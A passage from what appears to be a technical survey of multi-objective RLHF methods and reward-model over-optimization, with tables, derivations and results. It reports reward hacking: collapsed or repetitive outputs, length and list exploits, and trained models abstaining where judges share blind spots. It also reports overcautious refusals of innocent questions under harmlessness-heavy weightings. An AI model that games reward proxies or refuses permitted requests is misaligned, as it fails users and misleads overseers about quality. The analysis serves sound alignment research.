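Gu and colleagues counted a response as collapsed if any phrase of up to four words occurred more than three times, or if the response had fewer than five words. The collapse rate is a crude held-out measure. The table lists it alongside the hypervolume, the area enclosed by a method's front, which is larger for better fronts.

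| Model | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 18.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the full dataset | 35.7% | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.3% | 0.36 |
| MORLHF | 35.4% | 0.38 |
| RiC | 41.9% | 0.63 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% | 0.75 |

RiC ranked second by reward model score among the six methods that Gu and colleagues compared, but second to last by collapse rate. So a method can have a good Pareto front even when two in five of its responses are repetitive or nearly empty, and the problem doesn't show up in average reward scores.

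It is harder to say how much of this is due to conditioning. Fine-tuning on the full dataset, without scores in the prompt, produced a rate of 36 per cent, so most of RiC's increase over the original model may come from the data and the training settings. The RiC figure is also an average over eleven weightings, some of which set the target for one reward to its lowest score. A breakdown by target would show whether collapse is concentrated at extreme targets.

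An ablation by Gu and colleagues suggests that using a small set of high-scoring responses made nearly all the difference to how often the model collapsed. A model trained on only the 100 examples with the highest weighted sum collapsed 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.1 per cent for one trained on 100 examples chosen by their own method, which avoids weighted sums. Gu and colleagues themselves blame weighted sums, which they think lead a model to learn conflicting patterns.

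### Targets that the data cannot support

A model can learn what a score means only from responses that have it. If the scores in HH-RLHF were normally distributed, about five of its 160,000 responses would score above +4 on any one reward. For two independent rewards, one response in a billion would score above +4 on both. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so the combination should be rarer still, yet the default rule puts it in the prompt whenever a user gives the two equal weight. With p = 2, the target is +1.7 on both, which about one response in 400 would reach.

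Research on control problems has studied this shortage under the name of return-conditioned learning, where the "return" is the total reward of a sequence of actions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that with unlimited data the method achieves the return it is asked for, provided that actions have predictable results and that the return occurs in the data. Text generation meets the first condition, because adding a token to a text always has the same result. With limited data, the expected shortfall is at most

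(C/α) · H² · √(2L)

Here α is the share of the data that has the requested return, L is the model's remaining training error, and H is the number of steps. C limits how much more often a situation occurs under the conditioned model than in the data. If a whole response counts as one step, H and C are both 1, and the bound depends on 1/α. The error term is multiplied by 2 if half of the data meet the target, and by 30,000 if only one response in 30,000 does, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Training averages the error over all labels, so a model can be entirely wrong about a rare label with little effect on the average. The bound describes the worst case, and a model may do better by generalizing from nearby scores.

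Brandfonbrener and colleagues also produced the failure in a simulation. A point moved around a plane, earning reward in a central goal region and losing it in a ring around the goal. The training data came from a random walk, which usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so very few sequences had a positive total reward. Return-conditioned models trained on these data never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, the same models did well.

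In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the achieved return closely followed the requested return up to about the highest return in the dataset, then dropped sharply. Each of RiC's target scores is near the highest in the data for that reward, but the combination can be far outside the data. The online stage is a sensible response because it adds examples near the Pareto front. However, it cannot add combinations that the model is unable to produce, and it relies on the same reward models to select examples.

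A model that does reach an extreme target has a different problem because it must move far from the data. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* shows that imitating only successful attempts is a cautious way to improve a model, since it never lowers the success rate and changes the model only as much as success depends on the model's choices. However, the permitted change is large when success is rare. For whole responses it equals 1/α − 1, where α is the fraction of responses that meet the target. This is measured in χ² divergence, which penalizes shifts towards rare responses more heavily than KL does. The change is 1 for a target that half the responses meet and about 30,000 for a score above +4. In KL terms, the second target is about 10 nats from the data, roughly as far as Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000 run.

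The guarantee also covers only the criterion used for selection. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* illustrates this with 100 options. One pays about 0.9 reliably. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payments are mostly close to 0 or close to 1. The learner starts by choosing at random and then imitates the choices that paid more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92 per cent of the time and a typical volatile one about 30 per cent, so imitation favours the reliable option. With a threshold of 0.99, the figures are about 1.5 and 6 per cent, and imitation favours the volatile options. Compared with selecting on the true objective, selecting on a proxy multiplies the improvement by

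√(I_proxy / I_true) × correlation

where I measures how much the chance of success varies between options, and the correlation is between the proxy's ranking of the options and the true one, weighted by size. A higher threshold separates the options more sharply, which raises the first factor. Past some point it also lowers the correlation, and the product can become negative.

In text generation, the reward model's errors take the place of luck. Suppose the reward model scores one style of answer erratically and the others consistently. The erratic style will supply a disproportionate share of the scores near +4, even if its answers are worse on average, and a model asked for +4 will learn to use it. When the prompt asks for the maximum on several rewards, the noisiest reward is the most vulnerable to this problem. A target that a fair share of ordinary responses meet would reduce both this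 risk and the shortage of examples. At equal weights, p = 2 sets targets much closer to that level than the default rule does, and in Yang and colleagues' ablation its Pareto front was about as good as the default's.

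## Policies trained on a weight vector

SteerLM and RiC train a model to reproduce responses that have the requested scores. A second family of methods gives the model a weight vector and trains it to maximize the weighted sum of the rewards, with no target score at which to stop.

### Separate models for separate weights

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), the simplest method in this family and one of the baselines for RiC, runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards once for each weight vector. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed eleven runs and 102 GPU hours to cover eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness with a 7-billion-parameter model.

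Rewarded Soups, the other baseline, needs only one run per reward. All runs start from the same model, and the weights w set the proportions in which the method averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Nθ_N

Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting model often produces a model that still works, but it may not behave like a compromise between them, and training never evaluates it on the rewards. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that MORLHF's Pareto front lay entirely outside that of Rewarded Soups.

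The models averaged into a soup are also the most exposed to over-optimization, since each one maximizes a single proxy. Li and colleagues' harmlessness-only model gave safe responses to 99.5 per cent of test prompts, mostly by refusing to answer, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.3 to −7.2. The helpfulness-only model's share of safe responses fell from 69 to 39 per cent. Bone Soups, a later version, trains each model on an unevenly weighted mixture of rewards, such as 0.7 and 0.3, instead of a single reward. It gave better fronts than Rewarded Soups in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, but the front collapsed for some mixtures, including the 0.6 that the original Bone Soups paper suggests.

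*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) treats the parameter change for each attribute as a direction that the user can add in any amount. On a 1-billion-parameter model, adding up to five times the verbosity change made helpfulness collapse at some settings. The results were smoother when Erdogan trained the changes on a linear approximation of the model.

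Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) pursues the same goal as MORLHF without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from pairs in which annotators preferred response y⁺ to y⁻ on one attribute, say helpfulness. Let g measure how much training has shifted the model towards y⁺:

g = β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

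Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes −log σ(g), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). MODPO adds the weights and a correction from a harmlessness reward model, r_harm:

−log σ( g/w_help − (w_harm/w_help) · [r_harm(x, y⁺) − r_harm(x, y⁻)] )

Suppose the weights are equal, the annotators' choices imply that y⁺ is 1 point more helpful, and the reward model scores it 2 points less harmless. The average loss is then lowest at g = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−2) = −0.5, so training shifts the model towards the response that annotators considered less helpful. Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same optimum as MORLHF, and they report that it uses a third as much computation. MODPO still needs one model per weight vector.

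### One model, one scalar per setting

A single model can cover all the weights if it receives them as input. At each training step the algorithm draws a weight vector from a distribution p, gives it to the model along with a prompt, and scores the response with those same weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

maximize over θ: E over w ~ p of E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x, w)

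This average may look like a compromise between settings, but the model sees w and can respond differently to each one. A sufficiently flexible model would reach the optimum separately at every weight vector, whatever p is, provided that p leaves out no region. With the KL penalty restored, the optimum at w is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y)) / β )

This is the solution for a single reward, with r replaced by the weighted sum. For any fixed weight vector, the model still maximizes one number, which includes the errors of every reward model with a positive weight. A weight-conditioned model may therefore contain an over-optimized policy for each weight vector.

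Spreading the weight across rewards reduces the effect of an error that only one reward model makes. Suppose a reward model overrates a response by 2 points and β is 0.2. If that reward has weight w, the error multiplies the response's frequency, relative to others, by e^(2w/0.2). This factor is about 22,000 when w is 1, 148 when w is 0.5 and 2.7 when w is 0.1. But the correct part of that reward's signal weakens equally, and a user can restore the full error by requesting a weight of 1.

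Lee and colleagues show that sharing one model also changes the effect of the KL penalty. If the reward weights had no effect on a model's output, each of N rewards would count at its average weight, 1/N under symmetric sampling, while the penalty would count in full. The same β would then restrain the model N times as strongly as one trained on a single reward. For real models, the effect falls between that extreme and the single-reward case. The fronts improved when Lee and colleagues reduced the penalty to compensate, although those runs were also allowed to diverge further. At equal β, a shared model may therefore look less over-optimized only because it has moved less from the reference model.

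### Three weight-conditioned models from 2026

The weights usually appear as text in the prompt. Lee and colleagues write "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and add a description of each objective. Without the descriptions, their model covered less of the Pareto front at the extremes. Panacea, an earlier method, instead uses the weights as scaling factors inside the small adapter matrices that fine-tuning adds to each layer.

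*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts each weight after a marker at the start of the prompt and trains on eleven fixed weightings. Its method, multi-objective control (MOC), combines a weighted sum of the rewards with a penalty on the distance between the average rewards and the weight vector, so weights of (0.8, 0.2) pull the rewards towards 0.8 and 0.2.

This makes the weights work partly as targets. If the penalty has a share c of the combined objective, the push on reward i is proportional to

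wᵢ − c · Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the current average reward. The push reverses once Rᵢ exceeds wᵢ/c, which is a stopping point of the kind that pure weighting lacks. But the algorithm recalculates c at every step, and the penalty switches off when the rewards are within a tolerance of the weights. The location of the stop also depends on the numerical scale of the reward models, which has no connection to the point where real quality peaks.

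He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on HH-RLHF prompts and compared hypervolumes. On humor and helpfulness, MOC reached 14.2 and the best baseline, MORLHF, reached 6.8. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC reached 10.2 and RiC 9.3. They traced MORLHF's front with only five weightings and the other methods' fronts with eleven, which puts MORLHF at a disadvantage. MOC also ordered the settings correctly on both pairs, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for RiC, though this measure ignores how far apart the settings are. Their diversity measure is the distance between average scores at different weights, so it doesn't measure diversity within a setting. They scored everything with reward models and acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

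In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier weight-conditioned method, MO-ODPO, gave responses with largely overlapping scores at different weights. Their own method, MI-EPO, is meant to address this. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative numbers that sum to one. If the distribution's concentration parameter is below 1, most draws strongly favor a single reward. At 1, the draws are spread evenly over all possible weights, and above 1, most are near equal weights. The researchers used 0.5 for one task and 1 for the other.

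The model writes two responses to a prompt that contains the weights. For each reward, the higher-scoring response is the preferred one in a DPO loss, and training minimizes the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its reward's weight. MI-EPO then draws a second weight vector at random and lowers the probability of the same responses under it, which makes responses to different weights easier to tell apart.

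These DPO losses use only the ranking of the two responses, which affects where training stops. If two reward models with weights 0.8 and 0.2 rank a pair differently, the combined loss is lowest at g = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If they rank it the same way, the loss keeps falling as g grows, however small the difference in scores. Different rankings therefore limit how far training pushes a given pair, but there is no such limit when both reward models make the same error. Different rankings are common in dialogue. Lee and colleagues found that their harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two responses the same way only 26 per cent of the time.

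On safety prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model, MI-EPO had a hypervolume of 2.70, against 1.54 for MO-ODPO and 1.13 for RiC. The gain over MO-ODPO was smaller with Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF (1.98 against 1.68), but larger when humor was added as a third reward (5.84 against 3.12). The spread of scores at a fixed weighting also fell by about half on the safety prompts, which Xie and colleagues count as a success. A narrower spread makes behaviour more predictable for the user, but it could also come from responses growing more alike, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. Xie and colleagues report no held-out measure.

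Lee and colleagues designed their method, MAESTRO, around the choice of p. In their tests, a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 5 was the best of three fixed choices when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humor and helpfulness. Average performance can also improve while performance on some weightings declines. If 10 per cent of the sampled weightings are hard, a model that loses 1 point on those and gains 1 point on the rest raises its average by 0.8, but its worst-case score falls by 1 point.

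MAESTRO therefore changes p during training, in competition with the model:

maximize over θ, minimize over α: E over w ~ Dirichlet(α) of E[w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N]

In each round, the algorithm first generates eight trial responses at weightings drawn from the current distribution. It compares each response's rewards with those of the other seven, shifts α towards the weightings that did badly, and draws from the new distribution for an ordinary PPO update. Lee and colleagues call the comparison step a heuristic because it does not compute the exact gradient of this objective.

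The table gives their results for Llama-2 7B on harmlessness and helpfulness, using prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it did worst.

| Method | Models needed | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 102 | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
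| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 1 | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 0.76 |

The advantage nearly disappeared on Reddit summaries, where MAESTRO and Bone Soups had almost the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47). The two reward models there were almost independent, which left little trade-off to learn. Baseline rankings also differ between papers. RiC beat Rewarded Soups in He and colleagues' tests but lost to it in Lee and colleagues' tests on dialogue. MO-ODPO was the strongest baseline in Xie and colleagues' tests, but Lee and colleagues could not get it to produce a spread-out front. They suspect that their base model was too hard to steer.

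The competition in MAESTRO uses only reward-model scores. It directs training to weightings where these scores are low, but it cannot detect weightings where they are wrongly high.

### Rescoring with other reward models

Lee and colleagues rescored the responses of every method with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but on HH-RLHF the rescoring revealed a problem with all the methods. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out one gave them low scores. In the harmlessness-heavy half of every front, responses became worse on both attributes.

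This is what we would expect if the policy at each setting were over-optimized. As the weight on harmlessness grows, the policy is optimized harder against that reward model, and past some point the held-out harmlessness score falls. Harmlessness is the easiest attribute here to satisfy, because a stock refusal is enough. The evidence is limited because the held-out scorer is itself a proxy, and the test compared finished models at different weights without tracking any of them during training. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because refusing is usually right there, but HH-RLHF is more informative for detecting over-optimization because it includes questions that a model should answer.

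RiC did worse than the reinforcement learning methods under the held-out scorers on both datasets. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC's training, which teaches the model to reproduce the behaviour of particular reward models. The result is evidence against the idea that requesting a score is safer than maximizing it. But RiC's default mapping always requests the top of the range for at least one reward, so the experiment did not test moderate targets. RiC also had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails before the rescoring.

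### What linear weights miss

In the earlier table of five responses, no weighting selected response C, although it was on the Pareto front and could be requested with a target vector. The same happens when a prompt has three possible responses with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Under weights (w, 1 − w), the balanced response always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while at least one of the other two has a weighted sum of 0.5 or more.

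A policy can also give each extreme response half the time. Its average score is then (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced response on both rewards, so the balanced response is not on the front for average scores. Lee and colleagues note that linear weights can reach the whole front when every mixture of policies is available, though they call this an idealization for any single model. If the two rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness, the half-and-half policy gives half the users a useless answer and the other half a dangerous one, but the fronts in these papers would show it as a good compromise because they plot average scores.

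The weights also don't reliably select the even mixture. At equal weights, both extremes and all mixtures of them have the same weighted sum of 0.5. At 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy gives the first response every time. A small simulation by He and colleagues, in which an agent earns one reward for catching fish and another for gathering wood, showed something similar. When they trained nine agents on fixed weighted sums, one of the two rewards tended to dominate, probably because the two tasks trade off at a nearly constant rate, so the weighted sum is highest at an extreme for almost any weights. MOC's agent stayed close to the requested proportions, as its partly target-like objective would predict.

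A KL penalty replaces the jump with a gradual change. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model at equal weights gives each extreme response 42 per cent of the time and the balanced response 16 per cent, for an average of (0.48, 0.48). At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first response rises to 79 per cent and the other two fall to about 11 per cent each. The penalty keeps the balanced response in use but does not favour it. How often the balanced response appears depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference model gives it 90 per cent of the time, the trained model at equal weights still gives it 77 per cent. As β approaches zero, the balanced response disappears with both reference models.

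### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Li and colleagues' method, gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), calculates a separate gradient for each reward instead of adding up the rewards. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises its reward fastest. GAPO rescales the gradients so that none dominates because of its size, then looks for their shortest weighted average. A small step along this average improves every reward at once, unless the average is zero, in which case no such step exists and training has reached a trade-off. The weights in the average change as training proceeds.

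GAPO takes no user preferences. A variant, P-GAPO, scales every gradient to length one and adds them up using the user's weights, with a separate training run for each weighting. It did better than MORLHF at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. GAPO can stop when the gradients of two rewards point in opposite directions, but P-GAPO doesn't stop there if the weights are unequal. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the opposing gradients cannot cancel, so if they are exact, the model keeps moving towards the favoured reward until that reward peaks or training ends.

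Li and colleagues evaluated GAPO with GPT-4o as a held-out judge, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness. They tried two ways of rescaling the gradients. The two methods had similar average reward-model scores (7.70 and 7.24 on one test set, 11.19 and 11.23 on the other), but GPT-4o rated the first clearly better.

They also tested the models on HH-RLHF prompts after training only on PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the model trained on helpfulness alone had a higher helpfulness score than GAPO (9.5 against 7.5). On HH-RLHF prompts, GAPO had the higher score from the same reward model (12.6 against 9.4). Part of the helpfulness-only model's gain was therefore specific to its training prompts, and training on a second reward seems to have limited this. GAPO had no weight vector in its prompt, so the benefit came from training on two rewards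 and not from letting users choose between them.

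## How much error a vector of targets lets through

RiC's poor results under held-out scorers don't show what more moderate targets could achieve. A simple calculation can show how much protection to expect at best, assuming a model that conditions perfectly on the requested scores. The numbers are invented, and real scores are unlikely to behave so well.

### Three scores, one of them noisy

Suppose people care equally about three qualities of a response, V₁, V₂ and V₃, and a separate reward model scores each one:

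Rᵢ = Vᵢ + Eᵢ

Across ordinary responses, the qualities are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors Eᵢ are also normal with mean 0, and they are independent of the qualities and of one another. Their variances σᵢ² are 0.25, 0.25 and 4, so the third attribute is the weakest, meaning the noisiest. The scores therefore have variances of 1.25, 1.25 and 5.

Suppose a developer adds up the scores and selects responses with a total of 9. The total has a variance of 7.5, and each component contributes to a high total in proportion to its own variance. The three qualities together contribute 3/7.5 of the total, or 3.6 points. The error in the third reward model's score contributes 4/7.5, or 4.8 points, which is more than half of the total.

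Now take a developer who requests the same score r on all three attributes. For a fair comparison, the request should be about as improbable as a total of 9. One measure of this is the squared standardized distance, which divides the square of each score by its variance and adds up the results. A total of 9 has a squared distance of 81/7.5 = 10.8. Three scores of r have a squared distance of

r² · (1/1.25 + 1/1.25 + 1/5) = 1.8r²

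which equals 10.8 when r is about 2.45. Because the request fixes every score, the expected quality for each attribute is r/(1 + σᵢ²), as for a single score. The table compares the two selections with two others.

| Selection | Expected scores | Expected qualities | Total quality | Error in third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total of 9 | 1.5, 1.5, 6.0 | 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| Equal targets | 2.45, 2.45, 2.45 | 1.96, 1.96, 0.49 | 4.41 | 1.96 |
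| Equal targets after scaling to unit variance | 2.12, 2.12, 4.24 | 1.70, 1.70, 0.85 | 4.24 | 3.39 |
| Total weighted by reliability | 2.45, 2.45, 2.45 | 1.96, 1.96, 0.49 | 4.41 | 1.96 |

Equal targets raise total quality by 22 per cent over the plain total and cut the error in the third score by more than half, because a very high third score can no longer make up for mediocre scores on the other two. But quality on the third attribute falls from 1.20 to 0.49, because the targets reduce the influence of the noisy score without making it more accurate. If the third attribute were harmlessness, a developer might reasonably prefer the plain total.

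The example leaves out differences in how easy the scores are to raise. These differences matter in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), which combines rewards in reinforcement learning.

### What a weighted sum can match

A developer who knows the error variances can do as well with a weighted sum of the scores. Weighting each score by its reliability, 1/(1 + σᵢ²), gives weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted total has a variance of 1.8, so a squared distance of 10.8 corresponds to a total of √(10.8 × 1.8), or 4.41. The expected quality is also 4.41, the same as with equal targets, and no other target vector at this distance gives a higher one.

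In this model, for any target vector, some weighted sum gives the same expected qualities at the same distance. The advantage of the vector is that a developer doesn't need to know how reliable each score is. They can request 2.45 on each attribute without knowing that the third score is noisy.

Even this advantage depends on the units. Equal targets work well here because one point of real quality raises each score by one point. Human ratings on a common scale might nearly meet this condition, but reward model outputs have arbitrary units. Developers can measure how much a score varies, but not how much of that variation is error. If they scale every score to unit variance, as Yang and colleagues do in RiC, the noisy score gets the same spread as the accurate ones, and equal targets and a plain sum of the scaled scores both yield 4.24.

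Targets do keep individual responses more balanced. The first quality has the same expected value with equal targets as with the reliability-weighted total, but its standard deviation is 0.45 with the targets and 0.80 with the total, because high scores elsewhere can offset a low first score in the total.

### The cost of a request in nats

Standardized distance is convenient for comparing scores, but it does not give the KL divergence. A request for the top 1 per cent cost log 100 nats in the earlier example, and the same reasoning covers any request. If a fraction p of ordinary responses meets it, a perfect conditional model gives each of them 1/p times as often as before, so

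KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(1/p) = −log p

A model that always meets a request must diverge from the base model by at least −ln p nats, where p is the fraction of the base model's responses that meet the request. The minimum divergence is 2.3 nats for a request for the top 10 per cent on one attribute. It rises to 6.9 nats for the top 10 per cent on each of three independent attributes, because only one response in a thousand qualifies. It would stay at 2.3 if the three scores always rose and fell together, and would exceed 6.9 if they conflicted. Many modest requests can require as much divergence as a few demanding ones, since asking for an above-median score on each of ten independent attributes also requires about 6.9 nats.

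In the Gaussian example, the vector still does better when the two methods have equal KL, but its lead in expected quality shrinks from 22 to 13 per cent. Suppose the developers set minimum scores instead of exact ones. Requiring a total of at least 9 gives a KL of 7.6 nats, while requiring at least 2.45 on every score gives 10.5 nats and an expected quality of 5.3. Raising the minimum total to about 11 also gives 10.5 nats, but an expected quality of only 4.7. The error in the third score is then 6.2 with the total and 2.9 with the separate minimums. A reliability-weighted total with the same KL would beat both, with an expected quality of 5.7.

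Exact targets require more divergence than minimums because they also exclude responses that score too high. Keeping a score within a band a tenth of a standard deviation wide, centred on its average, takes 3.2 nats and does not raise that average. With very narrow targets, much of the divergence goes into balancing the scores. Using the same divergence to raise a plain total of the scores would give higher quality on average, but far more error in the third score.

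Language models only approximate exact conditioning. They have few examples of rare requests to learn from, and because they write one token at a time, they must predict a finished answer's score from an unfinished one. Supervised training on the dataset also changes the model, so its divergence from the original language model can differ from its divergence from the data.

A model that responds weakly to requests, as SteerLM did when asked for toxicity, diverges by less than −log p and picks up less quality and less error. Experimenters therefore need to measure a trained model's divergence rather than infer it from the request.

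### Errors that several scores share

The example assumed independent errors, but reward models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Suppose N scores all measure one quality with variance 1. Each contains a shared error with variance c and a separate error with variance u. The average of the scores then has a variance of 1 + c + u/N, so if all N scores equal r, the expected quality is

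r / (1 + c + u/N)

Adding scores shrinks u/N but leaves c unchanged. With c = u = 0.5 and r = 3, one score gives an expected quality of 1.5, four scores give 1.85, and the expected quality stays below 2 however many scores are added. If the errors were entirely separate (c = 0, u = 1), four scores would give 2.4, and the expected quality would approach 3 as N grew.

Shared errors are worse for a vector of different attributes. Suppose each score measures its own independent quality but all of them contain the same shared error. When every score equals r, the expected value of each quality is

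r / (1 + u + N · c)

With the same numbers, this is 1.5 for one attribute, 1.0 for three and 0.75 for five. Independent qualities are rarely all high at once, but one shared error can raise every score. If the reward models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence all overrate long answers, a request for high scores on all three is partly a request for length. With three attributes, shared error accounts for half of every score. The effect would be smaller if the qualities tended to occur together.

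*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why errors that evaluators share are hard to detect. Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the errors they don't share, so they can agree closely while all being wrong. The paper also proves that no one can identify the shared error from the scores alone, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged. Developers therefore need outside evidence of quality, such as an exact check of the answer.

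If all N evaluators have the same error variance and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators are worth 1.6, and the number can never exceed 2. In a small test with real evaluators, four were worth about 1.5. However, Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned evaluator, and any independent noise in that reference looks exactly like an error that the four share. The true figure could therefore be higher.

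### What reward-model ensembles have shown

Researchers have tested the value of additional scores mostly with ensembles, groups of reward models that judge the same thing. An ensemble that uses its lowest score as the reward resembles a target vector, because a response must score well with every member. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported good results with this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, they trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

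One study compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses (8.4 nats), the gold score never fell when responses were selected by the lowest score or the penalized average. It did fall with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalized average reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which also lowered the final gold score.

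Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but those with different pretraining chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining. On Reddit summaries, choosing the best of 64 responses with such an ensemble beat the starting model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85 per cent for a single reward model.

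Some errors persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, against 8 per cent in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with few numbers. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near familiar examples, but far from them all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

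Training for quality and training for factual accuracy have opposite effects on length, so a summary can't easily score well on both by being very long or very short. This suggests one way separate attributes could help more than an ensemble, but it is untested because Eisenstein and colleagues trained for the two separately.

Research since then has mostly supported the less favourable view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators first improved at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy later fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit on the same kind of problem. With 32 candidate answers per question, five evaluators chose a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did, and overrated their choices less.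 None of five other ways of choosing or combining evaluators clearly beat the plain average on correctness. The comparison is limited because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced an error shared by evaluators into the model trained on their judgments. They trained language models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if a language-model judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Four judges from four developers all doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. When the judges were strict enough to accept only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers, the trained Llama model replied "I don't know" for 89 to 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known,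 but for no more than 6 per cent of present-day ones.

A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still removed at least 85 per cent of the former-state capitals. When each judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would, the share removed ranged from 3 to 42 per cent, depending on the judge. Stricter selection therefore made the judges' effects more alike.

The same experiments suggest that errors about single answers matter less. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. A model trained on many prompts therefore carries over to new questions little of a judge's one-off mistakes, which are the kind an ensemble averages away. It does carry over errors about whole categories, which the judges in these tests often shared.

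### Qualities that nobody scores

Even perfectly accurate scores can cause over-optimization if they leave out something people value. For example, Wang and colleagues note that training on automatically checked answers can encourage a model to guess or invent its reasoning, because only the final answer counts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility is continuous and rises with each of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. An AI system maximizes a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The theorem states that utility eventually falls to any level one cares to name, however low, under the following conditions:

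- For every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.
- Optimization continues until the proxy approaches its upper limit.

The first condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every such proxy.

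Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. Optimizing only the first two attributes raises utility to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5. Even though every score is exact, utility then falls to about 14, when the first two are near 7.1 and the others are at zero.

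The theorem holds for any increasing proxy on the scored attributes, so changing the weights cannot prevent the loss. A target vector can avoid it by setting targets below the limit. In the example, requesting 5 on both scored attributes would keep utility at its peak. But the scores alone are not enough to identify 5 as the right target, and requesting 7 on both would bring utility back down to 16.

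Conditioning also does not push unscored attributes to their minimum. It leaves them distributed as they are in responses with the requested scores. They still fall if they conflict with an attribute that the request raises. In the Gaussian example, an unscored attribute with a correlation of −0.5 with V₁ would drop by about 1 standard deviation under equal targets.

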